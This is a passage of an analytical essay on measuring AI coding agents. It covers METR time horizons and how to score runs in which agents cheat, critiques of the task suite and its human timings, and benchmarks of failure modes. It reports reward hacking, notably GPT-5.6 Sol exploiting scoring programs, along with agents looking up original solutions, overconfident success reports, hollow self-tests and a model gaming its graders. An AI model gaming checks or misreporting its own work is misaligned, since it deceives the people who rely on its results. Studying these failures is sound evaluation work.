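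The ranking also depends on the success rate used. Opus 4.6 has almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at 50% but a shorter one at 80%. That could be a real difference in consistency or just noise, since the intervals overlap at both rates. METR estimates the slope of the curve separately for each model, and the slope is hard to estimate with so few long tasks. A METR researcher tried giving all models the same slope, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. With a common slope, the ratio between the two horizons would be the same for every model, so the ranking would be the same at 50% and 80%.

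Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change the result for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours, the figure METR first published, to something like 8 or 20. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the published figure to 12 hours for the same model on the same tasks.

Longer tasks would narrow the intervals, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and four attempts would cost at least $32,000. Some of those attempts would probably fail. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to take several weeks away from their jobs. As tasks get longer, METR will probably have to rely more on estimated human times, the part of the method that critics already trust least.

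### How to score an agent that cheats

An agent can pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. METR calls this reward hacking and normally looks for it by hand and with language models. According to Metavert, METR judged in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report that at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

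The problem was much worse with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert gives three 50% horizons from METR's report of June 2026, which differ only in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The range from 11.3 to 270 hours spans 4.6 doublings, or over 16 months of progress at the recent rate. METR said it did "not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement".

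Suppose an agent makes ten runs on some long tasks and gets three honest successes, three honest failures and four passes by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three of six) if the cheating runs are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. When cheating is common on long tasks, the scoring rule raises or lowers the success curve for those tasks. The curve is fairly flat there, so the task length at which it crosses 50% can change a lot.

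None of the treatments shows what the model can do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent could not have done the task properly, but it may have cheated because that was quicker. Leaving those runs out assumes that the agent cheats about equally on tasks it can and can't do. It probably cheats more when it is stuck, in which case 71 hours is too high. The highest figure measures how well the model can get a passing mark, which may matter for safety. But for someone who needs working code, 11.3 hours is the most sensible figure to plan with, because a run that cheats produces nothing they can use.

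### Equal multiples are not equal steps

The formula for the wait treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. It gives the same wait for going from 3 to 30 minutes as for going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard.

They used METR's public results for 26 models on all 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that can rise at different speeds in different places:

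ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI, was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, tasks that take a person longer are hardly any harder for a model. A model that can do the 2-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do the 30-minute ones, and its horizon can jump tenfold as a result.

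To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, the researchers split the tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models the two curves nearly coincide, so the correction barely changes the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6.

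The study does not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. It also found that a direct estimate of each model's ability (the α in the formula), once rescaled, is almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how much the models have improved, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

The consequences are larger for forecasts, because nobody knows the shape of f beyond 30 hours, where the original suite ends. If f has another flat stretch, for example between 40 and 200 hours, horizons will rise quickly through it, and progress will seem to accelerate suddenly. If f gets steeper there, horizons will appear to stall although the models are improving as fast as before. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of f with every set of horizons, so that readers can see which is happening.

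### Witkin's criticism of the tasks and human times

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argued in January 2026 that METR's benchmark says almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. One objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR's own paper on the method lists five ways in which they differ from real work:

- A program can score every task, which leaves less room for value judgements.
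- The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require the agent to use a scarce resource efficiently.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the result.
- The environment usually changes only when the agent changes it.

METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they share certain features of hard real-world work. No model in its March 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. That figure is now out of date because the best models have improved greatly since then, but agents may still do worse on messy tasks than on clean ones. METR says that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic scoring.

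Witkin's second objection is that models may have seen the answers. He could match 35 task groups in METR's original suite to their designers' contamination ratings. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. The public material probably raised some scores, though his count cannot show by how much.

He is most critical of the human times. The original suite had 286 successful timings for the 97 tasks that supply most of its range, about three per task. METR recruited the testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, so slower work earned them more money. If the human times are too long, the horizons are too long as well.

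Hourly pay gave testers less reason to work slowly than it might seem, because they could also earn bonuses for success and speed. Testers received $50 to $100 an hour, and Witkin himself describes the bonuses. A tester who succeeded got half the hourly rate times the average time that all testers had spent on the task, and the fastest tester also got the full rate times that average. If the rate is $75 and the average time is four hours, an extra hour of slow work earns $75 but may lose the tester the $300 speed bonus. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR thinks this system pushes its times toward the shortest that people need. METR also acknowledges that counting only successful attempts makes the times too short, since people who would have needed longer may have given up.

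Another bias goes the other way. The testers start each task without knowing the code or the project, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than a professional would need for equivalent work in their own job. It compares its testers to new hires or freelance contractors.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much such errors matter. It reran METR's analysis with the human times treated as uncertain and accounted for tasks with few or no successful attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. If the human times for all tasks were off in the same direction by as much as two testers typically differ, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Including the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

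The doubling time holds up because it depends only on the ratios between models' horizons. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, and the ratios stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, however. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger testers.

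Witkin is therefore right to distrust a statement like "this model can do 12 hours of work", but his objection to the human times does little to weaken the claim that horizons double every few months. His separate concerns about realism and contamination would remain even with better estimates of human times.

A team using the formula for the wait therefore has to measure L in METR's hours. If the team's own programmers work 2.3 times as fast as METR's testers, a job that takes them 40 hours is a 92-hour task on METR's scale. That adds 1.2 doublings to the wait, or a little over four months at the recent rate.

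### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Two companies have published results for work that their own researchers give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that agents completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight hours. The curve for Opus 4.6, a model released months earlier, predicts success rates of about 70% on three-hour tasks and 60% on six-hour tasks in METR's suite.

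In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, and about nine minutes at Google, based on a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible and some failures came from faulty tools.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates gives a similar length. It places each group of tasks at the middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale) and draws METR's type of curve through the two points:

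| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length at which the curve crosses 50% | 51 min | 2.2 hours |
| Length at which the curve crosses 80% | 13 min | 16 min |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he made an adjustment and this calculation doesn't. Two points are also too few to fit a curve reliably, especially at 80%, where the estimated length is far below those in the data. Still, the table suggests that the disagreement is over the length at 80% success, which hardly grew. The length at 50% doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. If that is right, agents at OpenAI have become much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones, and METR's finding that the two trends are similar does not apply to this work.

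Naam compares his figures of 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google with what METR's scale would predict for the newest models. The predictions are 33 and 41 times as long, which would mean 80% horizons of about nine and six hours. METR had not measured these values; Naam extrapolated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The longest 80% horizon in METR's October data file is 3.1 hours, for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. The gaps for October's models are probably somewhat larger than this, because models had improved since Mythos Preview.

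Part of the remaining gap exists because METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR times outsiders who are new to the project. OpenAI's figures are estimates of the human work required, and if they refer to researchers who know the code, the same job will count as much shorter. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. A tenfold speedup would cut METR's 3.1 hours to about 19 minutes, close to OpenAI's 16, but Naam points out that it would not close a 33-fold gap. Ten is also the upper end of the estimate, so differences in the tasks must explain some of the gap too.

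METR's tasks differ greatly from the work that researchers at a company give to agents. METR writes its tasks so that the instructions contain everything a newcomer needs and a program can check the result. Company researchers give agents jobs from their own work, with instructions that may assume knowledge the agent doesn't have. They also choose which jobs to give, and this affects the success rate. If they give agents harder jobs as the models improve, the rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability. If they keep back jobs they expect an agent to fail, the rate will be higher than it would be across all their work. METR's fixed tasks avoid both effects, so they are better for comparing models, but they are less like the work a company wants done.

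METR says that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a professional's day of work, for much the same reasons that Naam gives. His criticism therefore mainly affects people who take a horizon from METR's chart and apply it directly to research or employment. His figures have a similar limit, since they come from research at two AI companies and may not fit a firm that builds websites or maintains a payroll system.

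OpenAI's data also suggest that length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. In October, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower for four-to-eight-hour tasks than for two-to-four-hour ones, but differences between kinds of work were several times larger. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Length may explain some of this spread, because monitoring tasks could be shorter. Still, knowing only that a task takes three hours is a poor basis for predicting whether an agent will finish it.

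## Failure modes that a pass rate does not show

Suppose two coding agents each pass 80% of their tasks. When they fail, the first agent's programs crash at once, while the second's run and give wrong answers. The second agent needs much more supervision, even though the pass rates are the same.

A failure mode is a specific, recurring way of going wrong, such as breaking a function that used to work. It differs from a hard task, which agents often fail for whatever reason, and from a low score, which means many failures of any kind. A failure mode can be common on easy tasks and in agents with high scores, and it may not affect the score at all if the tests don't check for it.

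### Share of failures and share of tasks

Researchers often report a failure mode as a share of all failures. That share can rise while the agent makes the mistake less often, because the total number of failures changes too. The rate per task is:

rate per task = (1 − pass rate) × share of failures

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 60% | 80% |
| Tasks failed | 40% | 20% |
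| Share of failures due to the mode | 25% | 40% |
| Share of all tasks affected by the mode | 10% | 8% |

The newer agent makes the mistake on fewer tasks, although the problem appears to be getting worse if you look only at the third row. The agent's failures have halved, so the mistake would have to cause more than half of them to affect more tasks than before.

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave agents 199 tasks on a framework for numerical computing and ran the project's existing tests after each change. OpenAI's Codex passed 36.2% of the tasks with GPT-5.3-Codex and 58.8% with GPT-5.5. It broke an existing test in 28.1% of tasks with the older model and 23.6% with the newer one, but the share of its failures that involved such a break rose from 44% to about 57%. The drop in tasks with a break is only nine tasks, which could be chance. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the share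 of tasks with a break fell from 27% to 16%, which is harder to explain by chance.

### Defects that the task did not mention

A contributor to Pytest, a tool that finds and runs a project's tests, changed how it recognises folders of installed packages. Nobody had asked the contributor to consider the package manager conda, and the change passed review. Twenty-three days later, conda users reported that Pytest was collecting tests from their installed packages, because conda did not create the marker file that the new code looked for.

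Patel, Liao and colleagues built the Foresight-SWE benchmark from 212 such cases in 35 projects (*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, 2026). Each case pairs a code change that did what its author intended but introduced a defect with a later change that repaired the defect. The median time between the two was 88 days. The agent gets only a description of the first change, and hidden tests check whether it completed the task and whether its code has the defect.

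On average, the 11 models completed the original task in 60.7% of cases. They completed it and also avoided the defect in only 14.8%. The lower figure is not the share of defects that agents anticipated, because it leaves out cases where an agent avoided the defect but failed the original task. Dividing it by the share of tasks solved shows how often an agent's otherwise correct work was free of the known defect:

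| Model | Task solved | Task solved and defect avoided | Defect avoided, among solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 6.1% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 24.5% | 32% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 92.0% | 20.8% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 18.4% | 22% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 80.7% | 11.3% | 14% |

Qwen3.5-27B solved the fewest tasks of the 11 models, but its solutions avoided the defect as often as those of Opus 5. It probably solved the easier tasks, where the defects may also be easier to avoid, so this does not prove that the two models have equal foresight. But it means the benchmark's headline rate could rise with newer models just because they solve more tasks.

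Most of the missed defects were not hard to fix. The researchers had a language model estimate the repair times, and it put 125 of the 212 repairs at under 15 minutes. Five of the models repaired a defect 91.2% of the time when given a description of it, but avoided it only 19.9% of the time when nobody mentioned it. In one case, the agent had to reorder two operations, which made the program read a Python generator twice. A generator gives its values only once, so the second read found nothing. All 11 models missed this problem, which the human fix solved with a single line.

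In every benchmark case, a human programmer introduced the defect and the project accepted it, so the human score on these tasks is zero by design. The results therefore do not show that agents are worse at this than people.

The rate also depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to consider cases that the task might not mention, its combined rate rose from 18.4% to 31.6%, while the share of original tasks it solved fell by only two points. Opus 5 gained most from reviewing its own finished work, which raised its combined rate from 24.5% to 35.9% but lowered the share of original tasks it solved from 77.8% to 68.4%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the prompt about unmentioned cases lowered both rates. The claim that agents rarely foresee defects therefore applies to particular prompts as well as particular models.

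### Shortcuts, false assumptions and ignored rules

Agents also make mistakes that come from misapplying what they were told. In April 2026, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 scenarios in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and staff. The agents worked by writing and running their own code. Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on the ten easy scenarios, but the agents' results got worse as the researchers added more rules and decisions. The study describes four failure modes:

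- **Lazy heuristics.** A company rule allowed orders only from American vendors. The agent ignored the country field in the database and picked vendors with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names.
- **Hallucinated facts.** The agent had to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed that they were in a fridge, found no fridge in the database and concluded that someone had already thrown them away. They were in the warehouse.
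- **Ignored constraints.** The agent approved a holiday request with scattered days off, although the rules required consecutive days.
- **Overconfidence.** The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded.

The researchers attribute the overconfidence to uneven feedback from the software. A wrong field name causes an error message that the agent can act on, while an order from the wrong vendor goes through without one. This explanation is plausible, and it would also apply to much ordinary programming.

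The study gives examples of these failure modes but does not count them, so it cannot show whether they are common or whether newer models have the same problems. Testers could count lazy heuristics, for example, by writing many scenarios in which the agent must look up a fact to apply a rule, and recording how often it guesses instead.

### Overconfidence and regressions in long projects

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures overconfidence. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 change requests each, from 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but nobody tells the agent the result.

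On average, agents completed 51% of the chains, meaning the final code passed all the hidden tests. Their mistakes tended to stay in the code. Only 14% to 33% of the failed tests ever passed again, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. Telling the agent each time a request failed, and giving it one chance to repair the work, raised the completion rate to 59%.

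An agent in this benchmark ends a request by submitting its work, whether it believes the work is correct or has run out of ideas. The failure rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether agents are overconfident. In a separate, more informative test, the researchers showed models finished code and asked whether it was correct. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

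Agents' own tests are not a dependable check either. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing self-test in each of 893 runs with Qwen3.6-27B. In about half the runs, the agent had chosen the module or file that contained the hidden tests. Even then, 28% of the patches (sets of code changes) from those runs failed the hidden tests.

BOBA-Bench also measures regressions, cases where a change breaks something that worked before. All ten models used the same harness, so it is possible to compare several generations:

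| Model | Requests completed | Chains with at least one regression |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 37.8% |

The regression rate nearly halved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5. OpenAI's newer models also improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but by less. Together with the TensorBench results, this is good evidence that newer agents break working code less often.

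How often agents cause regressions is harder to state than the trend, because it depends on what one counts. For Opus 5.5, 22.9% of chains had a regression, but each chain gave the agent 20 chances to cause one. If the risk was the same for every request and independent of earlier ones, it was about 1.3% per request, compared with 2.7% for Opus 4.8. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for web applications, counts tests and finds that 5.2% of those that had passed earlier no longer fully passed later. TensorBench's 16% for Opus 4.7 is a share of tasks, so the chain, test and task figures are not directly comparable.

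EvoWeb records which tests had passed before a change, which separates functions the agent broke from functions that never worked. Confusing the two is another common mistake. *FeatureArc* (2026) also states its denominators exactly. One of its regression rates counts only runs in which the agent completed every stage. This makes the rate clear, but an agent that rarely completes every stage will have few runs in the count, and they will probably be its easiest.

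### Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, look at more than test results. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

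Maintainers do not always agree, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved 68%. METR divided the agents' approval rates by this figure, so a 34% approval rate would count as 50%. The adjusted rate was still about 24 points below the score from automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches did not really solve the problem or broke other code, and others were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

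METR does not regard this as a fixed limit on what the agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can revise a patch after review. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automatic checks.

The reasons for rejection changed more than the approval rate did. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, approvals hardly rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and failed only on code quality. The approval rate does not show this improvement, just as a pass rate does not show failure modes. METR's data do not support the conclusion of a forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, that models had not improved at programming for over a year. METR found only weak evidence even for the smaller claim that approvals were rising more slowly than test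 scores.

METR's study has no models from 2026, but Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel, measures something similar. It has one score for passing tests of the program's behaviour and a stricter one that also requires good code. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 62.1% on the first and 34.7% on the second, so on about 27% of tasks its code worked but did not meet the quality requirement.

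The older Opus 4.8 scored 30.5% on the stricter measure. Ehrenberg says Opus 5's behaviour score was 40% higher than Opus 4.8's, which puts Opus 4.8 at about 44%, so on about 14% of tasks its code worked but failed the stricter measure. By this estimate, the failure mode was roughly twice as common with Opus 5. Opus 5 is still the better programmer, because it failed the behaviour tests less often and produced slightly more good solutions, but much of its gain on those tests came from code that worked but was of poor quality. The size of the change is uncertain because the two models ran at different effort settings and language models judged the quality.

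Cognition, which sells a coding agent, runs another benchmark of this type. The benchmark grades patches with hidden tests and with criteria written by maintainers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* listed 18 models with scores from 31.8 to 54.6, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest. Because the score combines test results with code quality, it cannot be used to extend METR's series or to distinguish working code that maintainers would reject from code that does not work.

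### Comprehension, test writing and refactoring

Most coding benchmarks ask the agent to fix a bug or add a feature. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* tests three other parts of a programmer's job. The agent answers questions about how a large program works, writes missing tests, or refactors code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. These are the best scores on each leaderboard:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Best score | Date |
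|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 124 | 45.4%, GPT-5.5 in Codex | May 2026 |
| Test writing | 90 | 67.0%, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | November 2026 |
| Refactoring | 70 | 54.8%, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | June 2026 |

The first and last scores are older than Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so today's best models may do better. The introduction to the test-writing leaderboard still says that top models score under 45%, but seven entries on the same page now score higher. By November, the best score was more than 20 points above that figure.

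SWE Atlas records why agents fail. To check a test that an agent wrote, the testers remove the code it is supposed to cover and run the test again. If the test still passes, it was not testing that code. The most common problem is that agents leave out tests that the task called for. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code in public projects. In most of the accepted fixes, the added tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the fix had worked.

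Scale Labs found that models passed the existing tests on 65% to 75% of refactoring tasks. The models differed more on whether they had completed the refactoring, with pass rates ranging from below 35% to 55%. A typical agent moved code to a new shared module but left the original copy in place. The program still works, so an ordinary test would still pass, but the next programmer may change one copy and forget the other.

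Newer models do better at both refactoring and test writing. On 30 of the refactoring tasks, Anthropic's Opus models rose from under 20% to 45% in eight months. In test writing, Opus 4.6 scored 36.7%, Opus 4.7 38.5%, Opus 4.8 49.6% and Opus 5 62.2%, all in Claude Code. However, Scale Labs changed the test-writing tasks in July 2026 after noticing that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were looking up the original solutions. Unless Scale Labs reran the older models, their scores come from a slightly different version of the tasks.

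### Insecure code and gaming the tests

Insecure code can pass every ordinary test, because those tests check what a program should do and seldom what an attacker could make it do. Patel and colleagues describe one specialised measure, SecureVibeBench, which checks whether agents repeat security mistakes that human programmers made, but it covers only C and C++. Foresight-SWE includes some security problems, but too few to give a useful rate for security, because only five of its 212 defects are in the most serious category, which also includes crashes and lost data.

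Most available figures on reward hacking, or gaming the tests, come from testers who were trying to clean up their scores. METR, for example, estimated that at least 16% of successful long runs were illegitimate. Such figures can change when the counting rule changes. Senior SWE-Bench leaves out tasks that leading models gamed. It dropped 12 of its 100 tasks in one edition and only five in the next, which gave each model three attempts at every task. This made it easier to get at least one legitimate result and keep the task, so the lower count does not show that the models gamed tasks less.

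### Measures exist, but few of them are repeated

Researchers already measure failure modes. Cuadron and Gupta cite eight other benchmarks from 2026 for long sequences of changes alone. But few studies measure the same failure mode in successive models under the same conditions.

| Failure mode | Measure | Several generations under one protocol? | What the results show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking working code | BOBA-Bench, TensorBench | Yes | Less common in newer models |
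| Missing an unstated defect | Foresight-SWE | Hardly; most models have no predecessor in the test | No clear trend |
| Working code that falls short of project standards | METR's review, Senior SWE-Bench | METR up to 2025; Senior SWE-Bench for two Opus models | Mixed |
| Missing tests, unfinished refactoring | SWE Atlas | Partly; tasks and settings changed | Scores are rising |
| Misjudging finished work | BOBA-Bench review test | Not yet | Close to guessing |
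| Lazy heuristics, hallucinated facts, ignored constraints | Examples from business software | No | No rates |
| Insecure code | SecureVibeBench, for C and C++ | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gaming the tests | Counts made while cleaning up scores | No | Depends on the counting rule |

Pass/fail scoring is one reason for the gaps. A failed run scores zero whatever went wrong, so someone has to read the code to find out more. This takes a lot of work. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition says that open-source developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, the 150 tasks in version 1.1 would take over 6,000 hours. Automatic methods reduce the labour but lose most of the material. Patel and colleagues began with 11,609 possible pairs of code changes and ended with 492 valid ones.

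Another reason it is hard to tell whether a failure mode is disappearing is that research papers tend to define a mode carefully but test for it only once, as the business-software study did. Companies with leaderboards keep adding new models, but they also revise the tasks and scoring to keep the leaderboard useful, so later results are measured under different rules from earlier ones.

### What a usable tracker needs

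Tracking a failure mode would start with a definition that different people can apply in the same way. For example, "a test that passed before the change fails after it" is precise enough for a program to check, while "the agent was careless" is too vague.

It would also count the opportunities to fail. An agent can cause a regression only if something worked before, and it can ignore a rule only if the task contains one. Without this count, a set of longer tasks would make the agent look worse even if it made mistakes at the same rate. An 80% chance of detecting the fall from 10% to 8% in the earlier example would require about 3,200 separate opportunities for each agent, so a benchmark with 212 tasks can detect only much larger changes.

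The protocol, including the harness, has to stay the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that updates to a coding agent's harness had made the agent's results worse. The project's more than 300 tests did not detect this because they checked whether the software worked, not how well the agent solved problems. However, an old harness may hold back newer models, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. The safest solution is to run each new model twice, once with the fixed harness to compare it with older models, and once with a current harness to see what users would get.

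Reruns can be smaller than the original study. Cuadron and Gupta ran every chain eight times per model, but for all ten models the completion rate from the first attempt was within five points of the average over all eight. One attempt per chain would be enough to notice a change as large as the one from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, at about an eighth of the cost.

Lastly, a tracker needs a penalty for needless caution. Foresight-SWE has none, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. An agent could raise its score by adding checks for every conceivable problem, and the benchmark would penalize the unnecessary ones only if they broke a test. SWE Atlas does have such a penalty for test writing. An agent fails the task if even one of its tests still passes after the relevant code is removed.

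For ordinary code, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes a method that removes one part of a patch at a time and reruns the agent's tests. If they still pass, that part may have been unnecessary. The method requires reliable tests left by the agent and more than one piece of code to remove, and only 1,027 of 6,724 successful patches had both. It would also count a sensible precaution as unnecessary if no test covered it. A foresight benchmark could reduce this problem by including the tests for the later defect, but a person would still have to judge precautions against defects that nobody has found yet.

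## What makes a limit last

The fact that a failure mode has lasted through three generations of models is little reason to expect it to last through a fourth. Language models failed at the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from 2019 until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 solved about three quarters of them.

A limit is durable if somebody gives a reason to expect it to survive new models and better test settings over a stated period. Without such a reason, we know only that models have not overcome the limit yet. In November 2026, Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a test of whether models get 544 elementary questions right every time, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google reports significant progress over the previous six months, and nobody has shown why it should stop, even though mistakes on questions this easy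 look like a sign of a deep flaw.

People usually give one of five reasons for expecting a limit to last:

| Ground | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow checking | Models improve fastest where training can score many attempts cheaply | Nobody can score this work quickly | Models will improve at it more slowly |
| Bounded computation | A model performs a limited number of steps before it answers | The task needs more steps than that | The model will fail |
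| Cost | People use agents only where agents are cheaper | The agent costs more than a person for the same result | People will keep the work |
| Missing information | An agent can use only what it has or can find | The right action depends on something it cannot reach | No model can do better than a good guess |
| Adaptive opponents | Attackers study a defence and change their methods | The agent must read text that attackers can write | No fixed defence will stay reliable |

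### Work that is slow to check

Companies train models to program largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This works well for code because tests can score thousands of attempts quickly. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is harder to apply. It may take years to find out whether the choice was good, and if the project fails, it may still be unclear whether the choice or the execution was at fault.

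Some of the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues at METR added in November 2026 are of this kind. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reported that METR employees considered none of them useful, but another summary of METR's post says the staff rated some as borderline, so it is safer to say that none was clearly useful. In a second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI agents, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

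These results show low performance at one date, but the argument is about slow improvement, and testing that would require running several generations of models on the same tasks. Epoch AI looked at the pace of progress on different tasks and found that it had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to verify. Progress had also not clearly accelerated on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without external tools, even though a program can score those problems too. Epoch's explanation is that companies have not recently trained models for that setup, although it also has too little early data to be sure. If that explanation is right, models can improve quickly on tasks that are easy to check, but only if companies train them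 for those tasks.

The success rates inside OpenAI don't fit the argument neatly either. Agents did much better at communication (69%), where quality is a matter of judgement, than at writing the code that runs finished models (25%), which is easier to test. The coding tasks may have been longer or harder, but the comparison shows that ease of checking alone doesn't predict which work agents can do today.

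The main objection is that training does not need a program as the judge, because people can grade the work, or a second model can grade it against written criteria. Companies have trained chatbots on human preferences for years. The objection is stronger for METR's task of scoring philosophical arguments than for its task of designing a new evaluation. Once people have scored a few thousand arguments, their scores can serve as an answer key, and a model can practise matching them. A new evaluation has no such key, so experts have to read each design and may have to build it to find out whether it is any good. If the argument from slow checking is right, models should reach human level at scoring arguments well before they design evaluations that METR wants to use.

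Training on a grader's opinion also creates a new problem, because a model may learn what the grader likes instead of what the task requires. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, and he does not know how OpenAI trained it. But METR saw similar behavior when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited weaknesses in scoring programs, and a grader's opinion should be at least as easy to exploit as a program.

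It is therefore reasonable to expect slower progress over the next six to twelve months on tasks that are slow to check. But slow checking is only weak evidence that progress will stop, because companies have a strong incentive to find better graders.

### Reasoning without written steps

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a problem needs more sequential steps than those layers can carry out, the model cannot solve it in a single pass unless it has learned a shortcut or memorized the answer. Mathematicians can prove versions of this bound, so it seems to be the limit most likely to last.

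Writing changes the calculation. When a model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result during the next pass and continue from there. A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can carry out up to about L × T steps in sequence:

| Tokens written before the answer | Upper bound on sequential steps, with 100 layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | About 100,000 |
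| 50,000 | About 5 million |

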